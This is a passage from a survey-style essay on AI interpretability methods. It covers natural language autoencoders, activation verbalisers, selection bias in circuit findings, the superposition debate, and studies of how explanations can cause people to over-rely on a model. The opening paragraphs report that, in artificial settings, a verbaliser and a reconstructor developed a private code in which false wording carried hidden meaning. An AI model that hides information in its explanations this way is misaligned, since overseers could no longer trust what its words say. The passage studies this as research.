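In small artificial worlds where every fact about each activation is known, Dingeto found that the reconstructor came to depend on false wording in all five runs with standard training. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in which a wrong word reliably stood for something else. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbaliser's texts, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

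Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested their own NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes caused only small losses, which is good evidence against a code in the exact wording or order. The tests might not reveal Dingeto's kind of code, because paraphrasing a false claim preserves the claim. So far, Dingeto has shown such codes only in the artificial worlds.

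### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even if every detail in an explanation were correct, a good reconstruction wouldn't show that the explanation explains anything. They imagine an NLA describing a state both as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part gives the state a purpose. If it adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class wouldn't change the score.

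In terms of the four strengths of claim, the first part is close to a content claim, and the second is a claim about use or reasoning. The score gives some support to the first part but cannot support the second. Even a true description may identify an internal state without explaining its role. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase suggests how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

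Šekrst and Geld accept that words about purpose affect the reconstruction, since changing "reward" to "penalty" changed Claude's answers. But they argue that the new word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does by steering the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about the limits of the score. They regard NLAs as a source of hypotheses, and they note that their measurements of confabulation cover only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model is thinking. Šekrst and Geld reply that treating NLAs this way works least well where people most want to use them. Researchers can check an explanation of a Russian reply against the training data, but if they suspect a hidden motive in a released model, they may have nothing to check the explanation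 against.

They propose separating the two parts of each explanation, so that readers can see which part the score supports, and marking statements of purpose as hypotheses until they pass a test. A researcher could use the NLA itself for the test, by editing only the statement of purpose and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the statement. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the statement predicts. They also want every explanation to be reported with the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

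### Whose knowledge is in the text?

A verbaliser is usually trained on much the same text as the model it describes. If it correctly reports that an activation concerns Italy and its capital, Rome, it may have decoded "Rome" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "Italy" and supplied the capital from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in two methods that preceded NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions, much like an activation oracle. The paper defines "privileged" information as information available inside the model but not from its input or its answers.

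They first repeated a common test, in which the verbaliser has to name, for example, a country's currency from activations. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only version both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. High accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser gets any information from the activations that isn't already in the text. The researchers also trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from this recovered text worked about as well as LIT on several of the tasks, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the input and then answering from general knowledge.

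Next they taught the model under study facts that a verbaliser couldn't know, by training it on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They then gave it the names and had the verbaliser answer questions about the model's activations.

| Facts | Which model learned them | LIT's accuracy across the six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of people with such names | The model under study | 1% to 72% |
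| Shuffled between people | The model under study | 0% to 8% |
| Entirely made up, including the names | The model under study | 0% |
| Entirely made up, including the names | The verbaliser | 12% to 45% |

The verbaliser did well only when the name suggested the answer. With the shuffled facts, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. The last row is the most worrying because the model under study had no information about these people, so a verbaliser that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but only the verbaliser had that list.

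Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. Their activation oracles, whose training was more varied than LIT's, named the right attribute about 14% of the time in open models and 35% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5% for an untrained open model. They argue that the low scores partly reflect a problem with the test. The models they trained on the biographies answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did barely better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not be clearly present in the activations. Their Taboo result supports the same point, since the oracle's training gave it no way of knowing which word a model was hiding.

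*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another test, which takes activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers the words would give the same answer each time. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead makes recovering the text an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a second answers questions from that reconstruction, which a person can read and check. This method recovered more of the text's gist and details than earlier methods did, but its design makes it better suited to finding out what the model read than how the model interpreted it.

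Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbaliser could draw conclusions that go beyond the activation. They suggest that this is less likely when it receives a single activation and no question. The best evidence on this point comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), which combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and passed the result to the released NLAs. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the texts contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), while the subtracted word almost never appeared. The texts named the expected word nearly as often when the activation for "woman" alone would never have suggested it. The verbalisers have also learned that queens are female kings, but they received no sentence from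 which they could have inferred that this was the topic.

They then took models trained to play Taboo and subtracted the original model's activations on the same prompt, which removes most of what the two have in common, including the prompt. The NLAs identified the secret word from the remaining difference for most of the models. Neither the prompt nor the verbaliser's training contained the secret, so the word must have come from the activations. This is the kind of result Li and colleagues asked for. It supports a content claim, for example that the difference carries information about "moon". A researcher would still have to intervene to find out how the model uses that information when it gives hints.

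## Where do the researcher's expectations and choice of examples enter?

The carrot couplet, the Dallas question and the Russian replies are well known because researchers picked them from a much larger set of cases. In some of these three examples, the researchers also had a good idea of what they would find. This limits how much anyone can infer from the published accounts about what the model usually does, though it doesn't make the accounts wrong.

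### From a behaviour to a figure

Researchers make at least seven choices before a reader sees a diagram and its caption. The explanation they expect to find can influence each choice.

| Choice | How it can favour the expected account |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Researchers can study a task whose steps they already know, such as finding a state and then its capital. |
| Prompt | They can try several wordings and keep the one that gives a readable graph. |
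| Method | They can trace features, neurons or attention heads and report whichever gives the clearest circuit. |
| Threshold | They can move the cut-off until awkward parts drop out and the expected ones remain. |
| Grouping | They can put features that don't fit into a broad group, or leave them out. |
| Wording | They can name a group after the step they hope it performs. |
| Figure | They can show the most convincing case and simplify the diagram. |

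A careful researcher could defend any one of these choices, but together they allow many different analyses. Suppose someone tries every combination of two methods, three thresholds and four prompt wordings, for a total of 24 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving a convincing graph by accident, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Analyses of the same behaviour overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that when the evidence fits many explanations, the risk of finding a false one that fits grows with the number of candidates.

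The grouping step alone can leave out many features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares how people and GPT-5 mini grouped features in 15 graphs. People placed an average of 34 features in groups. GPT-5 mini, which worked through every feature left after pruning, placed 208 in only slightly more groups (8.3, compared with 6.6 for people). The features that people left out may have been unimportant, but readers have to rely on the annotators' judgment about that.

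When the grouping is automated, researchers make this judgement as they write the instructions. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to decide from the prompt how finely to divide the features, to avoid groups for stop words and punctuation, and to drop irrelevant groups in a final pass. Without that pass, there were 11.1 groups per graph instead of 8.3. These instructions are sensible but could remove something that matters. For example, the Pythia feature that promoted "she" and "her" fired on function words and punctuation, so an annotator who saw only the passages where it fired might well have discarded it.

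The last two choices can lead writers to draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In inneratom-ai's comparison of Gemma 3 models, the share of its neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. A writer could report that larger models are simpler by plotting the share, or more complicated by plotting the number.

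### Expecting, selecting and naming

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it too much weight, affects the analysis itself. For instance, a researcher who expects the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin may find the "Texas" features and not check for a shortcut that bypasses them. But researchers can also revise their expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise its rhymes and changed their minds when they found features for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line.

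Selective display can occur without confirmation bias. A researcher might analyse 40 prompts impartially, then publish only the five that gave clear results. All five accounts may be true, but readers will overestimate how often the method works and how often the model behaves as the accounts describe.

Names can mislead even if the researcher analyses every case fairly and publishes them all. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics" in AI programs. Programmers would call a procedure "UNDERSTAND" or a data structure "GOAL", and people then took the name as evidence that the program understood things or had goals. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still found the program convincing.

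The same exercise works for attribution graphs. The sentence "The planned-word features are active at the newline" seems to settle whether the model plans. It could be rewritten as "Group G0034 is active at the newline, and suppressing it changes how the next line ends", which describes the evidence and lets the reader judge whether "planned" is the right word. The exercise would also have helped with the groups that ADAG labelled in the medical-advice experiment. Switching off one of them made the model's advice safer, and someone who knew that group only by a number would have had no reason to expect more harmful advice instead.

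Neuroscientists call a related mistake reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a brain region that earlier studies linked to fear, and concludes that the person is afraid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a central problem in brain imaging, because individual brain systems don't serve a single mental function. Someone who writes "the river features were active, so the model was thinking ahead to a river" makes the same kind of inference. They take a label that somebody wrote after looking at other texts as a report of what the feature is doing in this one.

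### A thousand graphs

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 attribution graphs, none of which reveals anything real about the model, and 1% of meaningless graphs look striking by chance. On average, 10 of the graphs will look striking, and the chance that none will is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The researcher could fill a paper with the striking ones without fabricating anything.

The Wikipedia search in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* was the same size. The researchers first filtered out snippets where the next word was a stop word or too easy to predict. GPT-5 mini annotated the 1,000 graphs, and a second language model, GPT-5.4, then rated them on several criteria for how interesting they were. The researchers used these ratings to choose ten graphs for review, found two of them interesting, and published both.

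One was the graph in which river features were active before "Fork". In the other, the model had to complete the sentence "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best". The model's most likely next words belonged to different award categories, such as animation and documentary, and the graph contained a group for each. The researchers suggest that the model promotes several possible continuations in parallel.

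These two graphs may be meaningful despite the similarity to the imaginary search. But a ranking always has a top ten, so the search would have produced ten graphs for review even if all 1,000 had been meaningless. The success rate is also unknown. It lies somewhere between two out of 1,000, which treats the 990 graphs nobody reviewed by hand as failures, and two out of ten, which counts only the graphs with the best ratings.

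This missing rate affects how far to trust a striking graph. Suppose half of the graphs that show a real mechanism look striking, and so do 1% of the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 graphs show a real mechanism, about 25 of those and 9.5 of the others will look striking, so 72% of the striking graphs are real. If only five show a real mechanism, the numbers are 2.5 and about 10, and only 20% of the striking graphs are real. The published figure could look the same in both cases. Selection hides which case applies, but it doesn't affect whether a particular graph is right, and further experiments on that graph can still settle the question.

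Selection can also inflate a measurement. Some brain-imaging studies picked the locations that correlated best with a behaviour, then reported the size of the correlation from the same data. Those locations stood out partly by luck, so the reported correlations were too large. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by choosing the ten features with the largest effect on a set of prompts and reporting their average effect on those same prompts.

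### What researchers disclose

Some researchers publish their success rates. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues state that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the case studies they present are successes. Readers who know this won't assume that the method can explain every answer Claude gives.

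The figure depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counted as satisfying. It also depends on the prompts they chose, and could be quite different for a random sample of what people ask Claude. It measures how often the method gives insight, not how the model behaves. When a graph gives no insight, the model may be doing something complicated, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

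The choice of task can greatly affect such rates. The annotation system that yielded two interesting graphs from the Wikipedia search had found the expected intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. For the capitals, the researchers knew which group to look for, and earlier studies had found that kind of circuit in other models, but they had no such guide for the Wikipedia snippets. The two results measure different things, but someone who read only about the capitals would still greatly overestimate how well the system explains unfamiliar text.

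Saying how many cases there were, even in one sentence, can change how people read a famous result. In 2020, *Zoom In*, a paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, used a circuit from an image model to introduce the idea that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Six years later, Cammarata wrote that this circuit was the only one they showed and "the only one I ever saw".

### The neuron for cats and cars

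The circuit came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that researchers analyzed in the first large project of this kind. The network's most famous neuron seemed to make no sense. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Researchers called such neurons polysemantic, or having several meanings.

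Their main explanation was superposition. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, so it would gain from using combinations. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts:

cat = (1, 0)  dog = (0, 1)  car = (1, 1)

The first neuron now fires for both cats and cars, which are unrelated. A later layer can still recognise a car, because a car makes both neurons fire. That layer also classifies a picture of a cat and a dog together as a car, but this does little harm if such pictures are rare.

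The circuit in *Zoom In* seemed to show this. A car detector in one layer fed into several neurons in the next that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

This view strongly influenced the field. If networks mix concepts arbitrarily, a list of what a neuron responds to reveals very little, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders.

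In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that they had misread the evidence. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's view that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata says the circuit was also a mistake, because no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

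Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron during training would show how these jobs are connected, but someone who saw only the final list of passages would think they were unrelated.

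The essay also reports an experiment in which Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would suggest.

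### How other researchers responded

Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI also had a business interest in the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

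*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

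These reported objections are all about how much follows from the V shape, not about the shape itself. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since a researcher might be able to name nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata has since said that some readers took the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

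In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two. Linsefors expects something like superposition in a language model's main stream of activations, which has to carry information between all the layers, but not in the neurons, where overlapping concepts would create too much noise. If so, neurons could be readable even though the stream connecting them still has to be unpacked. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting MLP layers into working parts that found fewer active parts than neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

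### Which evidence separates the two accounts?

The new description, "V shape", is neater than "cats and cars", but that doesn't show that it is right. Both descriptions were written by people who had looked at pictures of cats and cars. People are good at finding something that any two sets of pictures have in common, and in the BERT study annotators found patterns even in random directions.

But the two descriptions lead to different predictions about new pictures. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should fire on a folded collar or an open book seen from the right angle, and respond only weakly to a cat's face edited to remove the V but keep the fur and eyes. If it detects cats and cars, it should respond little to the collar and still fire on the edited cat. The result could also fall in between, for instance if the neuron needs both a V and something that looks like an eye or a headlight.

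Even a clear result would show only what this neuron responds to. Superposition also includes the claim that later layers recover each concept from a combination of neurons. Testing that claim requires intervening on the combination. Researchers could set the dog neurons to the pattern that was supposed to mean "car", check whether later car detectors respond, and compare the result with other patterns of the same strength. If Cammarata is right that nothing reads the combination, the car detectors should respond no more strongly to this pattern than to the others.

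The retrained network is good evidence that a network of this size doesn't have to be unreadable, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because the two have different architectures and may work differently. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons, which seemed to be expanding to cover related things. Choosing the hardest cases is sounder than choosing the clearest ones, although Cammarata still judged what counted as "related".

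Results from sparse autoencoders don't settle the question either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that these autoencoders can split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform meanings. Superposition predicts this, but an autoencoder might also split a V-shape neuron into "V on a cat" and "V on a car" because the two occur in different pictures. The split would then reflect differences between the pictures, even if the network doesn't use the distinction.

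The estimate that about 90% of neurons in a Qwen language model have one main job concerns a different kind of network and also depends on several of the choices in the table above. Early readers of the essay felt lost when a draft left the number out, so Cammarata put it back but advised people not to rely on it too heavily. The number can easily end up in a headline without that advice.

### One dataset, many teams

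Cammarata read the same circuit in two ways, years apart and with different expectations. In neuroscience, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much results depend on who does the analysis. They gave 70 teams the same brain-imaging data and the same nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and their conclusions differed on several of the hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes the study in its account of how neuroscientists came to re-examine their methods.

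The study measured disagreement, not bias. Teams can make different reasonable choices without hoping for a particular answer. But when reasonable choices lead to different answers, a researcher who hopes for one of those answers can make the choices that lead to it, often without noticing.

There seems to be no comparable study of interpretability researchers, and direct evidence about their biases is scarce. Some findings come close to such evidence. Annotators in the BERT study differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, two attribution methods often picked out different circuits for the same task, and few of the papers in the heatmap survey tested their claims. These findings don't show that researchers tend to find what they expect. To measure that, someone would have to give several groups the same graph, tell each group something different about what the model is supposed to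 be doing, and compare their labels.

### In defence of picked examples

Researchers have good reason to pick examples, because they cannot form a hypothesis about a mechanism from 1,000 average cases in which nothing stands out. Biologists also choose species in which the thing they want to study is easy to see. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* explicitly treats circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. It gives the example of the carrot couplet, where graphs and interventions first gave evidence of planning and later studies set out to characterise it properly.

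A single case can also be enough, depending on the claim. "Language models never choose a rhyme before writing the line" is false if one model does so once, however many poems the researchers searched to find that case. The experiment that replaced Texas with California is equally sound whether Dallas was the first prompt they tried or the fiftieth. Selection matters when a claim includes words such as "usually", "models" or "how Claude writes poetry", because they make it a claim about how often something happens.

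The defence depends on somebody doing the follow-up work. Several groups did it for the rhymes within about a year and found that the result holds for some models but not others. The car circuit in *Zoom In* also began as a hypothesis from one example, but if Cammarata is right that nobody has published a second example, the field built on it for six years without learning whether it was typical.

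## Do explanations make readers trust a model more than they should?

Even an honest and representative account of a model can mislead if readers conclude more from it than the evidence supports. Researchers study this by showing people a model's answers with and without explanations. Nearly all these experiments used heatmaps, charts or short justifications of a single answer, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read circuit diagrams or text from an NLA.

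Trusting a model more is reasonable if the model deserves it, but accepting its output when it is wrong is overreliance. To measure whether explanations increase overreliance, researchers need questions with known answers, a model that gets some of them wrong, and a comparison group that receives the same advice without an explanation. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the model. This is useful, but someone who reports high trust may still check every answer.

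### Misreading highlighted words

Some readers misread the map before the question of trust arises. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) recruited 50 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw heatmaps of 150 sentences from online reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random and differed between participants, so the researchers could separate the influence of a word's colour from that of the word itself.

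Only the colour indicated a word's importance, but other features also affected the ratings. Participants rated short words lower than their colour warranted, perhaps because short words fill a smaller coloured area. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher, which suggests that they mixed in their own ideas of what should matter in a review. Capital letters, a word's grammatical role and the number of sentences a participant had already rated also had an effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects with Wikipedia texts and SHAP scores.

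Replacing the coloured words with a bar chart removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the drift in ratings during the experiment. The participants were lay readers, and people who use heatmaps every day may do better. But these errors don't depend on the quality of the map, so a reader can misread even a perfectly faithful one.

### Data scientists and planted faults

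People who build models for a living also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Some used charts of SHAP scores. Others used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can plot and inspect each curve.

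The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the chart showed a spike there. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any suspicion or confusion about it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems with the data or the model, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

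In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it ready for deployment about as often as those who saw the correct charts. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

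Participants often turned the charts into stories of their own. One who saw the rearranged charts wrote that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Yet only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis measured in charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for charts of the model as a whole. An interpretability tool that produces only charts can therefore still lead to a misleading verbal account, because its users may write one themselves.

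The survey can't show that charts made people keener to deploy the model, since every participant saw some kind of chart. Many said they relied on performance figures or intuition. Participants with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. This suggests that expertise helps, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

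### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Studies that report only how accurate people are can easily miss overreliance. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model is right in a share a of cases. If an explanation makes people accept the model's advice more often by an amount d, whether the advice is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by

a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

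In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the model was right 87.0%. With a model that good, accepting its advice 10 percentage points more often would improve accuracy by 7.4 points, even if the explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Participants who had the model's help were right 74.6% of the time, more often than people working alone but less often than if they had followed the model every time.

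In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in many earlier studies, so they chose questions on which their model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a written justification of at most two sentences for the LSAT questions.

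On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. The model's own accuracy was 84%. People who also saw highlights chosen by an attribution method were right 88% of the time, which is not significantly different from 89%. Explanations gave no significant benefit on any of the three tasks.

Those averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the model was right but, on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The model got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about five points on the other eight. People could therefore become much worse at catching the model's mistakes with little change in their overall accuracy.

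The book reviews were an exception, with explanations making people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less. If so, an explanation is most dangerous when readers can't easily judge the answer themselves, which is often why they wanted the model's help.

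The researchers also tried explaining the model's second choice whenever its confidence was low. For reviews, this meant highlighting both the most positive and the most negative passages. These explanations made people less likely to agree with the model when it was unsure, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Even so, on the LSAT questions, 63% of those who received them found the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

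Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* describes an analysis of more than 300 measured effects from experiments on people working with AI. On average, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, which fits the results of Bansal and colleagues. An average near zero can mean either that explanations do nothing or that they help in some cases and harm in others.

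### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors are better placed than crowdworkers to notice bad advice in their own field. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help doctors notice it. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

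Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate version of the model and others from versions the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. For this version, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without a model's help, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

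| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11 points of accuracy when they saw the biased predictions. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

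The heatmaps failed differently from the explanations in the beer and LSAT tasks. They didn't increase clinicians' trust in the biased model, but they didn't reduce it either, although the bright areas were outside the lungs. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A map that marks the bones supports a claim about which part of the image the model used, and a clinician has to work out that the model may be using bone density to estimate age. A written explanation of this might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

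The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In this case, reviewing a heatmap was not a reliable safeguard, even when trained people saw it highlight an obviously irrelevant area.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation may make people trust a model more even if it tells them nothing. In a well-known social psychology experiment, researchers asked people at a library's photocopier to let them go first. When the researchers had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When they said they were in a rush, 94% agreed. When the reason was only that they had "to make copies", which is what everyone at a photocopier wants to do, 93% agreed.

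Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They divided 30 people with IT backgrounds into groups of ten. One group got no explanations, and another got real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The third group got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

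Only two of the ten people who read no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine agreed after reading empty explanations, which contained no information about how the algorithm worked, and ten agreed after reading real ones. Eight of the ten who read empty explanations also agreed that these made the algorithm more understandable.

The participants were planning meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion. If four of 20 people were going to choose the salad whatever they read, randomly splitting the 20 into two groups of ten would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. The real explanations also reported how certain the app was, and participants gave that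 certainty as their reason for choosing the salad.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include an empty explanation as a control. It would serve the same purpose in user studies as a network with random weights does in tests of heatmaps. If people trust a real explanation no more than an empty one, any trust the real one adds doesn't come from its content.

Other experiments show that a poor explanation can lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either did or didn't make sense to people. Those who saw the meaningless explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see how often it was right. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to guess whether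 a song had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI works. Fewer of these participants followed the AI, and people generally preferred their own intuition.

Explanations therefore don't always increase trust. In the classifier experiment, trust seems to have depended on an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it made sense to the reader, rather than on its faithfulness. Readers may then trust a bad model because its explanations sound sensible, or distrust a good one because it relies on patterns that people don't find meaningful.

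### What fluent prose adds

Prose can make an explanation much easier to use, because readers don't have to work out what a colour or an axis means. But a language model can write equally fluently about a strong result, a weak one or an error. The LSAT experiment gives some evidence of the danger. For its explanations, a researcher wrote a short argument for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. These explanations made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

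Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports a similar result from researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. Participants had to pass or reject proposals, and the researchers compared their decisions with the judgments of four experts. Participants agreed with the experts more when they saw a language model's recommendation. Adding a written rationale made the recommendation more persuasive but didn't increase agreement with the experts any further. This problem was greatest when the model recommended rejection.

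When Feldhus and colleagues compared prose explanations with heatmaps, their participants had backgrounds in computational linguistics but little experience with explanation methods. They rated GPT-3.5's texts as more helpful than heatmaps even for news articles (5.6 against 5.3 out of 7), where the texts didn't help them guess the classifier's answer any better than heatmaps did. Even when they guessed wrong on these articles, they rated the texts 5.1 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.1 for heatmaps. A reader's feeling of having understood an explanation is therefore weak evidence that they learned from it what the model did.

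The participants also liked the parts of the text that go beyond the measurements. In a questionnaire, eight of them rated the usefulness of associations and context at 4.5 out of 5 on average, summaries of the input at 4.8, and numerical scores at only 2.4. A developer who follows these preferences will tend to produce explanations with more background knowledge and fewer measurements. Such explanations may suit a reader who needs help with the subject, but they make errors about the model harder to see.

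Explaining a model through chat can increase overreliance on it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an interface that answered people's questions about the model. The conversation improved people's understanding and increased their trust, but users of both interfaces relied too much on the model. When a language model made the conversation more flexible, overreliance increased. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

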